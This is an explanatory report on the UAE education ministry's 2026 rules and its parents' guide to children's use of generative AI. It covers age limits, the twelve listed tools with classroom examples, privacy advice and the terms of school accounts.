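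Walid Lafi, one of the educators in the article, said pupils need the teacher's direct permission to use the tools. Another, Sharifa Ali, said any use of a permitted tool must be transparent and specific. A school that follows both would require permission and disclosure. Reports on the February rules left unclear whether pupils needed both.

Issa Al Radwan told the newspaper that families, too, want to know what the school allows and what it counts as cheating, though they don't object to the tools. "Use AI responsibly" is too vague to tell them that, unlike a specific rule such as "You may ask Gemini to explain the experiment, but you must write the conclusion yourself."

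Principals and teachers said that adopting the four platforms had led schools to redesign homework, projects and assessment for 2026-27, partly so that they could spot ready-made answers. Teachers can test a homework question by giving it to a chatbot first. If the chatbot answers "Explain why deserts are hot" well, the question needs changing. A teacher could instead ask pupils to measure the temperature in the sun and the shade outside their homes at three different times and explain the differences. A chatbot can help with the explanation, and a determined pupil could invent the measurements, but pupils can no longer complete the task just by copying an answer. Such homework takes longer to design and mark.

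The ministry has also given coursework less weight in grades. In the main subjects for Grades 9 to 12, school-based assessment now counts for 50%, down from 70% the year before, and central exams count for the other 50%, according to The National. Pupils can't use generative AI in the exams, so at least half the mark should reflect what they can do without it. The ministry said the new balance should reflect pupils' actual performance and strengthen the schools' role, Aletihad reported. It did not give AI as a reason for the change.

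These schools are not typical of the private sector, at least in Dubai, where few private schools follow the ministry's curriculum. Controls on AI had become common beyond these schools by the first week of term, when Emarat Al Youm found schools restricting access to tools, reviewing their homework and tightening controls on pupils under thirteen. Ghadeer Abu Shamat, principal of GEMS Al Khaleej International School, told the newspaper that controlling younger pupils' use of these tools takes more than sending out instructions.

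### Dubai's planned rules and its platform for parents

KHDA's planned 2027 guidelines concern when children should begin using technology. Abigael reported on 1 October that the regulator wants to prepare pupils for a digital world while preventing excessive or inappropriate use. "Technology" is broader than AI, so the guidelines may also cover tablets and screen time.

The most useful thing KHDA could set is a starting age. Some Dubai schools let primary pupils use AI tools in teacher-led sessions, despite the ministry's minimum age of thirteen. If KHDA also chose thirteen, those schools would have to stop unless it made an exception for such sessions. If it allowed supervised use from age ten, Dubai would permit something the ministry's rules forbid, and schools would need to know which rule applied to them.

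Parents in Dubai got some help with AI before schools did. On 14 October the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which the Dubai Future Foundation oversees, launched Generation DubAI, a website that helps parents understand AI and follow how their children use it, according to Emarat Al Youm. The site is free and available in English and Arabic. The two organisations made it with Dubai's Community Development Authority, which reviewed the content. KHDA is not a partner, and the site is not meant to replace a child's school, so its advice does not count as school rules.

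The site has three kinds of material. "Moments" take about five minutes, deal with a real situation at home and end with one thing to try. "Guides" are short references on subjects such as what not to share with an AI tool and what to ask before using a new app. "Activities" are for parents and children to do together, some without a screen. According to Gen DubAI's FAQ, parents don't need an account, and the site's operators use no advertising trackers and do not knowingly collect personal information about children.

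Generation DubAI does not push families to use AI, and it states that parents have the right to limit or avoid it at home. It draws on research and conversations with more than 60 families in the UAE, and on guidance from organisations such as UNICEF. Talking to about 60 families can show what parents worry about and whether the advice makes sense to them, but not whether it changes what children do. This first release is described as a pilot, and further improvements are planned.

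## 26 November 2026: what the ministry's guide tells parents

The parents' guide is about decisions made at home, such as whether a child may ask ChatGPT for help with homework, whereas the ministry's earlier rules were mainly about what happens in school. The ministry issued the guide with the office of Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The National's *UAE unveils AI guide for parents to support responsible use* (2026) describes a nationwide initiative to put families at the forefront of the country's AI push in classrooms.

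Al Amiri, the education minister, wants parents to have practical guidance so that their children can benefit from new technology safely and stay curious. She presented the guide as part of a partnership between school and family. Al Olama has the broader aim of putting knowledge within reach of every family and raising generations that help develop future tools as well as use them. In the WAM release that Al Bayan published, neither minister sets a target, such as how many families should receive the guide, so it will be hard to tell whether the guide has worked.

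The guide is a simple reference for people with no technical background. According to the release, it explains basic terms such as algorithm, data and machine learning, describes how AI affects children's development, and gives advice on supervising children, checking information and protecting privacy. It also has a chapter on the AI curriculum, a set of practical tools, and answers to parents' questions about how schools teach AI, assess pupils and train teachers.

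### Effects on children's development

The guide covers four areas: cognitive development, social and emotional development, health and physical growth, and digital and ethical development. WAM's release mentions opportunities for learning, creativity and problem-solving, and calls for balanced use that suits a child's stage of development. It does not list both a benefit and a harm for each area, and Al Bayan's later articles supply only some of those missing.

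The cognitive effects are the clearest. The opportunities in the release are mostly cognitive, and the guide warns that excessive use may weaken attention, memory and creativity. AI can therefore both help and harm creativity, depending on how a pupil uses it. A pupil does some creative work by asking for ten story ideas, rejecting nine and rewriting the tenth, but none by handing in the first story. Al Bayan reports no figure for how much use is excessive.

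For social and emotional development, the release links healthy limits on devices to preserving children's interaction with other people, presumably out of concern that time with a chatbot replaces time with friends and family. For health and physical growth, the guide recommends regular breaks and activities away from screens, advice that applies equally to watching videos. Neither the release nor Al Bayan gives a benefit specific to either area.

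On digital and ethical development, the guide warns about copying schoolwork and spreading false information. Children benefit from trying out AI with their parents and judging the results, because they learn what the technology can and can't do.

### Eight risks

Ibrahim (2026), in *«التربية» تحذّر من 8 مخاطر لاستخدام الأطفال الذكاء الاصطناعي دون وعي*, lists the eight risks that the guide associates with careless or unguided use. He explains them briefly, but it is easy to think of ways each could happen:

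1. AI may produce information that is wrong, incomplete or out of date. A model that finished training before August 2026 could give a Grade 10 pupil the old balance between coursework and exams.
2. Answers may be biased or discriminatory because of the data behind the model. If most photographs of engineers in that data show men, a request for a poster of engineers will probably produce men.
3. A child may accept an answer as fact without questioning or checking it. A made-up date then goes into an essay, and the child may remember it for years.
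4. Relying entirely on AI may lead to bad decisions. A fifteen-year-old might drop physics after a chatbot gave the wrong entry requirements for an engineering degree.
5. Entering personal data may expose sensitive information. A pupil who wants help with a competition form might paste in the whole form, including a home address.
6. Children may reveal personal details or secrets in conversation. A child who is upset after an argument at home can easily tell a friendly chatbot things that no form would ever ask for.
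7. A company may store or process the information and files that a child shares, or outsiders may obtain them. Deleting a conversation from a phone doesn't necessarily delete the developer's copy.
8. Using AI without careful thought may produce unsafe or unsuitable results. A child who asks for an exciting chemistry experiment, without mentioning that it is for the kitchen, could get instructions that are dangerous there.

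Several of these risks can occur in sequence, as when a chatbot gives a wrong answer and the child believes it, then acts on it. Parents can't correct the model, but they can prevent the harm by teaching the child to check its answers. Bias is harder for a family to notice because each answer can look reasonable by itself. One poster of three male engineers is weak evidence of bias, and few parents will ask for twenty posters to look for a pattern.

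All eight risks, except perhaps discrimination, concern harm to the user or the user's privacy. The guide names respect for others as a core value, along with fairness, honesty and privacy, but it doesn't list a child using AI to hurt someone else as a separate risk. The February rules covered this by banning deepfakes and bullying.

### Seven kinds of information to keep private

The guide tells parents and pupils not to share seven kinds of information with AI tools, according to Ata in *Does your child use AI?*. It explains in general terms that entering such information could expose sensitive data, and that children may disclose it without meaning to. The harm would depend on the kind of information.

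| Information | How sharing it could cause harm |
|---|---|
| Personal information | A name, school and birthday together are enough to identify one child, and a stranger could use them to pretend to know the family. |
| School login details | Anyone who obtains the password can read the pupil's messages or hand in work under the pupil's name. |
| Identity card numbers | A fraudster could use the number to impersonate its owner, who can't replace it as easily as a password. |
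| Photographs | Someone could turn them into a deepfake, and a school uniform in the background shows where to find the child. |
| Locations | A regular route or meeting place shows where the child will be and when. |
| Private family information | Details of an illness, a debt or a holiday affect relatives who never agreed to share them. |
| Sensitive school data | A class list or a set of marks exposes other children too. |

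The new list includes passwords, locations and family matters, which weren't among the personal data that Ata listed from the classroom rules in February. It doesn't list audio and video recordings separately, though a child's voice would surely count as personal information.

Most of this is easy to follow because the tools rarely need the details. A chatbot can correct an essay without the name at the top, and "my friend" works as well as the friend's real name. It is harder when the schoolwork is itself personal. If an English teacher asks for a page about a family holiday, a pupil who wants a chatbot to check the grammar has to share something about the family. Leaving out names, dates and the hotel removes most of the danger, but a strict reading of the guide would rule out even the edited page.

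The ban on photographs makes sense for pictures of people, but pupils also photograph printed exercises to ask for an explanation, and Ata doesn't report an exception for those pictures. A picture of a fraction problem is probably harmless if it shows no name, face or school logo.

### Help with homework

The guide allows pupils to use AI to help with homework. Al Bayan reports that they may use it for brainstorming, revision and practice but must not copy its answers directly. According to the guide, AI can support learning but can't replace a pupil's own effort or creativity.

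A Grade 9 pupil writing an essay on water shortages could ask Copilot for eight possible angles and choose one, which is brainstorming. After writing the essay, he could ask it for ten questions on the topic and answer them without his notes, which is revision. Asking for the essay itself and copying it would break the rule, even if he changed the title.

Editing falls between those cases. The guide's examples include correcting language mistakes and improving explanations, so it allows some help with a finished draft. How much help is reasonable depends on what the teacher is marking. A geography assignment with corrected spelling still shows what the pupil knows about rivers, but in an English assignment the spelling may be part of the mark. A pupil who asks the tool to point out mistakes and then fixes them himself learns more than one who accepts a corrected version, and the teacher still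 sees his own writing.

The guide asks parents to teach children how to acknowledge AI help properly. Al Bayan gives no required wording, but a useful note would name the tool and explain what it did, for example: "I used Copilot to suggest topics and test me afterwards. I wrote the essay myself and checked the figures in my textbook." Writing only "I used AI" is too vague, because the teacher can't tell whether the tool supplied one idea or every paragraph.

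The guide recommends checking answers against trusted sources. For a mathematics problem, the pupil can solve it alone first and then compare results. For a factual answer, it helps to look up each name, date and number in the textbook or on an official website. If the chatbot cites a web page, the pupil should open it to check that it exists and supports the claim. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a weak test, since the second reply comes from the same model and may repeat the mistake.

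The guide suggests that parents discuss how their child used AI, what it helped with and what needs improvement. They don't have to mark everything themselves. A parent who has forgotten their chemistry can still ask "How do you know this is right?" and notice when the child has no answer.

### The age recommendation

The guide recommends generative AI for pupils aged 13 and over. For other tools, it tells families to follow the developer's age guidance, consider the child's maturity, and supervise where necessary. The age recommendation is less strict than the February ban that Education Middle East reported.

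The likely reason is that the guide addresses parents. The ministry can forbid a tool in a classroom, but it has less power over what children use at home. Al Bayan does not report that the guide repeals the classroom ban, and the word "recommends" alone does not give a twelve-year-old permission to use ChatGPT at school.

It is less clear what younger children may do at home. The guide encourages families to try AI together in homework, writing and art, and Al Bayan mentions no minimum age for these experiments. Its examples for the twelve tools include material for Grade 3. A parent could type while an eight-year-old suggests a story and checks the result for mistakes, which fits the spirit of both pieces of advice, but giving the same child an account would be much harder to justify.

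### Seven suggestions for families

Al Bayan reports seven suggestions for building children's understanding of AI at home:

- Talk with children about AI and take part in what they do with it.
- Teach them to use it responsibly.
- Set a good example.
- Learn about it together.
- Explain it with examples from everyday life.
- Set healthy limits.
- Treat AI as a companion that supports learning, within a balanced and ethical framework.

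The guide insists that parents need no special expertise for this. Interest, curiosity, regular conversation and healthy habits are enough.

The everyday examples are well chosen because children have already come across most of them. They include voice assistants, apps that make recommendations based on a user's preferences, traffic predictions, and school platforms that adjust the level of the work. During a slow drive, a parent could explain that a map app uses road data to predict traffic and may suggest a different route. If that route turns out to be slower, the child also learns that a prediction can be wrong.

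To set healthy limits, the guide recommends a timetable for apps and devices, regular breaks, and keeping devices in shared family rooms. Keeping a laptop on the kitchen table makes it more likely that someone will notice a child copying an answer and talk to them about it, though it won't prevent the copying. Al Bayan gives no recommended number of minutes for any age, so families have to set their own.

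Setting an example may be the hardest suggestion to follow. A father who has a chatbot write his emails but tells his daughter to write her own essay will need to explain that the purpose of her essay, unlike his emails, is to practise writing.

The word "companion" is an odd choice in a guide that also warns about children telling secrets to chatbots. A child who thinks of the tool as a friend is more likely to confide in it. "Study aid" would convey the same message with less of that risk.

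### Advice that depends on the school

Parents can act on much of this advice right away without the school's help, by moving the laptop, keeping passwords out of chatbots, checking a date and waiting until a child turns 13. But the guide also tells parents to have children use AI tools that the school or the ministry approves or recommends, and not to let them use just any online app for schoolwork. Public apps may have age restrictions, create privacy risks or show unsuitable material.

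This is sensible, but parents need to know which tools qualify. They can find the twelve tools in the guide, but probably can't see the authorised list for government schools. A school may also be stricter than the ministry, as Dubai British School in Jumeirah Park was about ChatGPT. Parents at such a school can't tell from "the school or the ministry" which one to follow. The school is the safer choice because its teachers will mark the homework.

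Parents also have to ask the school how pupils should acknowledge AI use and whether pupils need permission before using it. The answers may vary by teacher, so a short note on each assignment would help more than a general policy.

The guide tells parents to contact the school immediately about cyberbullying, hacking or misuse of data. According to Ata, school administrators will then direct them to the right reporting procedure. Parents can find out in advance whom to call, particularly outside school hours. A child who has typed a school password into a chatbot should change it straight away, without waiting for the school's directions. Ata doesn't report what a school can do about a photograph or family secret that is already on a company's servers.

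## The twelve tools and what the guide suggests doing with them

Some of the twelve tools in the parents' guide answer questions in writing, while others generate pictures, songs or small websites. Ata describes each tool in a few words and gives twelve classroom examples from the guide. The article links only the last three examples to named tools (Gemini, ChatGPT 5 and Copilot). But all twelve examples appear in the same order as the tools, and each suits the tool in its position, so the guide almost certainly has one example per tool. The table pairs them on that assumption.

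| Tool | Maker | What it produces | The guide's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | Canva | Presentations, posters and images | A science fair poster on renewable energy |
| ImagineArt | Vyro | Images and videos | A picture of the solar system with labelled planets |
| Suno | Suno | Songs and other audio | A short song for memorising the groups of the periodic table |
| Lovable | Lovable | Working apps and websites | A simple game that tests biology vocabulary |
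| Perplexity | Perplexity AI | Answers with links to web pages | An explanation of gravity with documented sources and real-life examples |
| NotebookLM | Google | Answers and study material based on the user's documents | A study guide with key themes and discussion questions |
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | Finished work from tasks with many steps | A whole curriculum turned into a weekly plan with learning objectives |
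| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Text | An explanation of Arabic grammar rules for Grade 6 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Text, including summaries and explanations | A summary of essential mathematical concepts for Grade 7 |
| Gemini | Google | Text and images | A simple story that introduces Grade 3 to recycling |
| ChatGPT 5 | OpenAI | Text and images | Ten mathematics practice questions with answers for Grade 8 |
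| Copilot | Microsoft | Text, including inside Microsoft's office software | A review of a geography essay for language errors and weak explanations |

Several of these are jobs for a teacher, such as planning a year's curriculum. The teacher would also have to produce the recycling story, because a Grade 3 pupil is too young to use Gemini in class. The guide includes sample prompts for teachers and pupils, according to El Mawkef Al Arabi's *الإمارات تدرج 12 أداة ذكاء اصطناعي للتعليم* (2026). Al Bayan reports that in all the examples, pupils must still do the thinking and analysis, complete the task and check the results.

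### The four chatbots

ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude are general-purpose tools, and the guide's examples for each would work just as well for the others. Any of them can write a story about recycling or find the spelling mistakes in an essay. For a school, the most important difference may be which one comes with the accounts it already has. Copilot will be easier to introduce in a school that uses Microsoft's email and word processor, and Gemini in one that uses Google's.

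The name "ChatGPT 5" is out of date. ChatGPT is an app, and GPT-5 is the language model that OpenAI put into it in August 2025. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November 2026, shortly before the ministry launched the guide. A pupil who opens ChatGPT now will probably get a newer model than GPT-5.

The ministry presumably doesn't want pupils to hunt for an old version of ChatGPT, so the entry probably means whichever version OpenAI currently offers. Similarly, the private schools that Ibrahim described in September listed "Bing AI/Copilot", although Microsoft had dropped the Bing name from its chatbot in 2023. Parents can ignore these labels, but they matter to anyone who wants to know whether the ministry tested a particular model.

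The four chatbots may also differ in how readily they guess when they can't answer a question. A fourteen-year-old who can't recognise an invented date is better off with "I don't know", but a school comparing chatbots should also look at how many questions each can answer. Suppose one can't answer 40 questions out of 100 and guesses at a quarter of those, while another can't answer 15 and guesses at 60% of them. The second guesses far more readily but gives nine wrong answers, while the first gives ten.

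### Falcon

Falcon is the only tool on the list from the UAE. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, develops it. Ata correctly calls it a language model. It is therefore an odd entry on a list of tools, because a pupil needs a website or app to use it.

Falcon is also a family of models. TII has released several generations since 2023, ranging from models small enough for a laptop to ones that need a room of specialised computers. It has trained some of them specifically for Arabic. A small model from an early generation and a large recent one are both called Falcon, but they can give very different answers to the same question.

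A pupil could use a Falcon model in three ways. The simplest is through a chat website, which TII has offered for Falcon. Another is through another company's app built on a Falcon model, perhaps without showing the Falcon name. The school could also download a model and run it on its own computers, since TII publishes many of them for anyone to use. Pupils' questions would then stay in the school, but someone there would have to install and maintain the model and add filters for unsuitable material. Ata doesn't report which of these the ministry has in mind.

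Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, is a sensible choice for Arabic grammar, although its origin doesn't prove that it explains the subject better than Gemini or Claude would. A parent or teacher who knows Arabic can quickly test it with a rule that confuses learners. Numbers from three to ten take the opposite gender from the noun they count, so "five boys" is *khamsat awlad*, with the feminine form of five, and "five girls" is *khams banat*, with the masculine. A model fails the test if it states the rule correctly but gives *khamsat banat* as an example, a mistake that a Grade 6 pupil learning the rule may not notice.

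### Research tools: Perplexity and NotebookLM

Perplexity searches the web, and NotebookLM works from documents the user provides. When a pupil asks Perplexity a question, it finds web pages that seem relevant, passes text from them to a language model, and shows the model's answer with links to the pages. The links are its main advantage in school because pupils can use them to check the answer. But they can also make an answer look better supported than it is, since the linked page may be a poor source or may cover the same topic without supporting the sentence beside the link.

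With NotebookLM, a pupil might upload a chapter on the water cycle and ask for ten revision questions. The tool finds relevant passages in the chapter, writes the questions from them and shows where each answer came from. This suits revision well because the teacher will test pupils on that chapter. But NotebookLM will usually repeat a mistake in the document. If a pupil's notes mix up evaporation and condensation, a study guide made from them probably will too.

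The guide's example for NotebookLM is unclear. Ata describes it as analysing "dictated text", and El Mawkef Al Arabi uses the equivalent Arabic phrase. This most likely means any text the user supplies. If the ministry meant a recording of a lesson, the February rules would require the teacher to first get consent from everyone in the room.

### Pictures, videos and songs

Canva is mainly a design program, with generative AI added. A pupil can ask it for a poster on renewable energy and then change every heading, colour and picture by hand, so mistakes are easy to fix if someone finds them. The most likely mistake is a neat chart with invented percentages. The pupil should replace them with figures from a named source or delete the chart.

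ImagineArt generates images and videos from a description, and its output is harder to correct because the result is a finished picture. For a picture of the solar system, a pupil should count the planets, check their order from the Sun and read every label. Asking for a picture with no words and adding the labels afterwards in Canva is usually safer, and it makes the pupil work out which planet is which, which is the purpose of the exercise. The sizes will probably still be wrong, because Jupiter is about eleven times as wide as Earth and drawing the planets to scale would leave little room on the page for anything else.

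Suno turns a description into a complete song with lyrics, melody, instruments and vocals. Users can also supply their own lyrics. It is the tool on the list least like what most people consider a study aid, but teachers have long used songs to help children memorise things.

### Tools that build and act: Lovable and Manus

The user describes an app in ordinary language, and Lovable writes the code and runs the result. Ata calls Lovable a tool for "building AI applications", which could mislead, since the apps don't have to contain any AI. For the guide's biology game, a teacher could ask for a quiz that shows a definition and four possible terms and gives a point for each correct choice.

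The teacher doesn't need to read the code, but should play the game to the end before the class does, to check for mistakes. For example, the answer key might define osmosis as the movement of any substance from a high concentration to a low one, which is diffusion. Osmosis is the movement of water through a membrane that lets water pass but blocks some dissolved substances. With that answer key, pupils who knew the difference would lose a point. The teacher should also make sure that the game doesn't ask for pupils' names for a table of high scores, because the February rules forbid entering personal data.

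Manus is an agent, a tool that can carry out a task by taking a series of actions. Its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, and Chinese officials began reviewing the sale the next month. A school should therefore find out who controls Manus before opening an account.

When a user asks a basic chatbot to turn a curriculum into a weekly plan, it writes the plan in its reply. An agent can open the curriculum document, list the units, look up the school calendar, count the teaching weeks, spread the units across them, write the objectives and save everything in a spreadsheet. After each step, the software feeds the result back to the language model, which selects the next action. This continues until the model marks the task complete, and the user may see only the finished spreadsheet.

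An early mistake can affect every later step. If the agent finds last year's calendar, every date in the plan may be wrong. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If it gets each of twenty steps right 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all twenty right only about 67% of the time. The real figure may be higher because agents catch some of their own mistakes, but a teacher should still compare the plan with the curriculum unit by unit.

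A chatbot that only writes text can mislead a pupil, but someone has to act on what it wrote for it to have any further effect. An agent with access to an email account or a shared folder can send the wrong message or delete the wrong file by itself. Brand names are no longer a reliable guide to the difference, because some versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude can also browse websites, run code and work through tasks. Schools would do better to ask what a tool can access and change than whether its maker calls it an agent.

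### Three of the examples in practice

The reports don't include the ministry's sample prompts, so the prompts and results below only illustrate what a class might type and get back.

#### Ten mathematics questions for Grade 8

A teacher could type, "Write ten practice questions on percentages for Grade 8, with worked answers. Make the last three harder." In one of the harder questions, students might have to find the final price of a 200-dirham jacket after a shop raises the price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%.

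The jacket ends up at 192 dirhams, because the first change raises the price to 240 and the second takes off 20% of that, which is 48. It is easy to answer 200 instead, because the two changes seem to cancel out. Current models rarely get a question like this wrong, which makes the occasional mistake in an answer key harder to catch, since a teacher who has found no errors in the last thirty sets will be tempted not to check the next one.

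The questions are more likely to have problems than the answers. The model may write a question that makes no sense, such as one about a class of 25 pupils of whom 30% are girls, which gives 7.5 girls. It may also write ten versions of the same question, or use compound interest before the class has learned it. The teacher can find all these problems by solving the ten questions without looking at the answers and then comparing. Pupils revising with the set should also try the questions first, because reading a worked answer beforehand makes a question seem easier than it is.

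#### An explanation of gravity with sources

A Grade 9 pupil could ask Perplexity to "explain how gravity works, with two examples from everyday life and sources I can open." A good answer would explain that all objects with mass attract one another, more strongly when their masses are larger and less strongly when they are farther apart. It might give a falling ball and the Moon's orbit as examples.

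It might also wrongly add that astronauts float in the International Space Station because there is no gravity there. Plenty of web pages repeat this, so a search won't necessarily prevent the mistake, but the pupil can check the claim with a calculation. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, which is about 6,370 kilometres on the ground and about 6,770 in the station, roughly 400 kilometres up. Dividing the first distance by the second and squaring the result gives about 0.89, so gravity in the station is nearly nine-tenths as strong as on the ground. The astronauts float because they and the station are falling around the Earth together.

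A pupil can check most claims by reading the linked page and seeing who published it, without doing a calculation. A physics textbook or a space agency is a better source than a website that sells telescopes. Some claims about gravity are even easier to test, such as the claim that heavy things always fall faster. The pupil can drop a coin and a heavy book from the same height and listen for when each one lands.

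#### A song about the periodic table

The periodic table has eighteen groups, or columns, which is far too many for a short song. The best prompt would ask for just one. A teacher could ask Suno for "a cheerful thirty-second song that lists the metals in Group 1 in order: lithium, sodium, potassium, rubidium, caesium, francium".

The song may drop francium because the line is too long, or replace caesium with calcium, which sounds similar but belongs to Group 2. If the prompt had asked only for "Group 1", the song might have begun with hydrogen, which is at the top of that column but isn't a metal. A mistake in the song is worse than an ordinary one because the song is meant to make the words hard to forget, so a pupil could still remember "calcium" in the exam.

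The safest method is to write the lyrics, check them against the periodic table in the textbook and then give them to Suno to set to music. Someone should listen to the whole song with the lyrics in hand, in case the voice skips or garbles a word. Pupils will also learn more by writing the lyrics themselves than by typing a one-sentence prompt.

### What changed after February

The November list includes all four platforms that the ministry approved in February and adds eight more: Canva, ImagineArt, Suno, Lovable, Perplexity, NotebookLM, Manus and Falcon.

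Their variety grew even more, since the February platforms were all chatbots or assistants. El Mawkef Al Arabi says the November examples were meant to show that AI tools have uses in education beyond conversation and writing text. That is useful for teachers, who might not otherwise think of a vocabulary game. The wider range also gives schools more kinds of mistakes to look for, since checking a song takes different skills from checking an essay.

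Ata reported that the February tools were chosen for their fame and skill with language. Those reasons could also justify adding Falcon or Perplexity, but they're no reason to choose ImagineArt over another image generator, or Manus over another agent. None of the reports on the November list explains why the ministry picked these eight.

### Does being listed mean being approved?

In February the word was "approved", and Ata described the tools in the annex as "authorised for learning and teaching purposes". Neither November report calls all twelve tools approved. Gulf News uses softer wording. Its article says the ministry has "identified" the tools, its headline says the ministry "lists" them, and the page's title calls them "recommended". El Mawkef Al Arabi uses an Arabic verb that means "included", and adds that the guide neither requires schools to use the tools nor ties them to particular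 curricula.

The three official documents have different purposes, though a reporter may have written "identified" only to avoid repeating "approved".

| Document | Written for | What a tool's inclusion means | Generative AI tools known to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex to the classroom rules, February 2026 | Schools | The ministry has approved the tool for teaching and learning | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude |
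| Authorised list, 2026-27 | Government schools | Government schools may use the tool | None, because no public copy is available |
| Parents' guide, November 2026 | Families | The ministry suggests the tool and gives an example of its use | All twelve |

A recommendation doesn't exempt a tool from the February ban on unapproved platforms that Education Middle East reported, or from the September limits on government schools that Al-Ittihad reported. But it does satisfy the guide's advice to families, which covers any tool that the school or the ministry "approves or recommends". A pupil who uses Suno at home in line with the ministry's advice could therefore break its rules by using it in a government school.

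It would be strange for the ministry to publish classroom activities for tools that its own classrooms may not use, and this is the best argument for treating all twelve as approved. The ministry also promised in February to update its guidance regularly. Both November reports say the tools are for the safe and responsible use of generative AI in classrooms, which is almost word for word the title of the February guide. The ministry may have expanded the February annex without announcing it and then copied the longer list into the guide for parents.

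But the list doesn't look like the result of a formal approval. The two departments that evaluate tools for government schools need to know exactly what they are evaluating. "Falcon" could mean any of many models on several websites, so nobody could check whether it keeps children's data safe without first deciding which website or app pupils would open. "ChatGPT 5" refers to a generation that OpenAI has replaced. Both names are adequate as examples for parents, though.

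None of the published reports shows that the ministry vetted the eight added tools. They describe no tests, no criteria and no review of how the tools handle children's data, though the ministry may have vetted them privately. El Mawkef Al Arabi notes that the ministry has announced no details of how it will monitor the tools' use or evaluate their effect on learning. The ministry could clear up most of the confusion by saying whether the eight are on the authorised list.

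Until it does, the four February platforms are approved and the other eight are best treated as suggestions. Private schools have more room to decide, because the authorised list applies only to government schools. The ministry suggested using Suno to make a periodic-table song, but a chemistry teacher in a government school who wants to do this should first check whether Suno is on the authorised list and submit it for evaluation if it isn't.

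## Who may use the tools: age limits, school accounts and pupils' data

A pupil may use one of the twelve tools at school only if the ministry's rules allow it, the school agrees, and the pupil is old enough under the maker's terms. Parents are most likely to overlook the maker's terms, which can bar a pupil from using a tool even when the ministry and the school allow it. The ministry approved Claude for schools in February, but its maker, Anthropic, bars minors from using it, as Jiang reports in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (2026).

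### What the makers allow

The table gives the terms for pupils and the date of either those terms or the account describing them. A dash means that the point is unconfirmed, and a school should check it in the maker's own terms.

| Tool | Minimum age | Parental consent | School edition for pupils | Can inputs train models? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | 13, or younger through the school edition | The school obtains it for under-13s in the school edition | Yes | Not in the school edition; Free and Pro users choose in their settings | May to June 2026 |
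| NotebookLM | None in the school edition | — | Yes | Not in the school edition | 2026 |
| Gemini | None in the school edition | — | Yes | Not in the school edition | 2026 |
| Copilot | 13 in school accounts | — | Yes | — | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT 5 | A teen version exists; exact age — | — | The free workspace for teachers excludes pupils | — | September 2026 |
| Claude | 18 | Makes no difference | The classroom product is for teachers only | — | September 2026 |
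| ImagineArt, Suno, Lovable, Perplexity, Manus, Falcon | — | — | — | — | — |

The six tools in the last row probably have age limits too. ConductAtlas' *Minimum Age Requirement for Service* (2026) reports such a clause for 281 of the 352 platforms that the site tracks, or about four in five. Falcon is a special case because a pupil may reach it through another company's app, whose terms then also apply.

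Canva's terms allow children under 13 to use only the school edition. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says in *Canva* that these pupils need an invitation from their teacher and may use the AI tools only under classroom supervision. Canva promises not to train AI on content made by users of the school edition, according to ConductAtlas' *No AI Training on Canva Education Content* (2026). Free and Pro users have a privacy setting that covers AI training, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Canva (Magic Studio) train on your data?* Pupils using a personal account should therefore check that setting before they start work.

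Google has renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook, although its *Quickstart Guide to Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook for Admins* (2026) still gives the old web address. A parent who looks for "NotebookLM" in a list of school apps may not find it and might wrongly conclude that the school has blocked it.

Of the four chatbots the ministry approved in February, only Gemini and Copilot have a version that a school can run for a 13-year-old, at least on the terms Jiang describes. The teen version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in August, works only with personal accounts. If a Grade 9 teacher wanted a class of thirty to use it, the school would have no way to switch off the pupils' accounts. The February rules also forbid opening outside accounts for pupils without permission.

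Jiang was writing about American schools, and a government can negotiate its own terms. None of the reports on the twelve tools mentions an agreement on terms between the ministry and OpenAI or Anthropic. If there is one, parents would benefit from knowing about it.

Age limits can also change quickly, so a school that checks a tool's terms only once can end up with outdated information. In June 2024 Google offered Gemini through school accounts to American pupils aged 13 and over, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). By August 2026 it had opened Gemini to pupils of all ages in Classroom, the platform that teachers use to set and collect work.

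### How a school account differs from a personal one

The pupil or a parent accepts the maker's terms for a personal account, and the school is not a party to the contract. With a school edition, the school or the authority above it signs up, creates the accounts and decides what those accounts can do. Two pupils can therefore use the same chatbot under quite different terms.

Google includes Gemini and Gemini Notebook free in all its education editions. It promises that no one at the company will review what users enter in these accounts and that it won't use this data to train models. For NotebookLM, the promise covers uploaded files, questions and answers. Users under 18 get stricter content filters. The first time one of them asks Gemini a factual question, the app automatically checks the answer against Google Search. After that, pupils presumably have to start the check themselves.

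A company that promises not to train on pupils' data may still store it. The school's administrators set how long Google keeps pupils' conversations with Gemini, and can search and export them. This helps when a pupil has used the chatbot to write threats or seems to be in danger. It also means that a member of staff could read what a fifteen-year-old tells Gemini about a family argument. Schools should explain this to pupils before they first log in, because a chatbot looks private.

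Canva gives schools similar control. The *Privacy Information Statement* from the Department of Education in Australia's Northern Territory reports that schools directly control pupils' data and can ask Canva to show, correct or delete it. Canva stores the data on Amazon's servers in the United States. If a school closes its Canva account, Canva deletes all its pupils' accounts. Users can keep their work by downloading it before they leave.

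#### What administrators can switch off

In Canva, an administrator can give a feature to everyone, to selected groups or to no one. The features include the image generators Magic Media and Dream Lab, according to Canva's *Setting up group or class permissions*. A large school system could allow Dream Lab for Grade 8 and block it for Grade 5. A separate setting controls whether Canva can use the school's content to train AI.

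Canva blocks generative AI apps for pupils by default but allows them for teachers, according to its page *App Restrictions for Students*. These are apps that users add to Canva, often from other companies. The page doesn't make clear whether Canva's own image generator is also blocked by default, so an administrator has to check.

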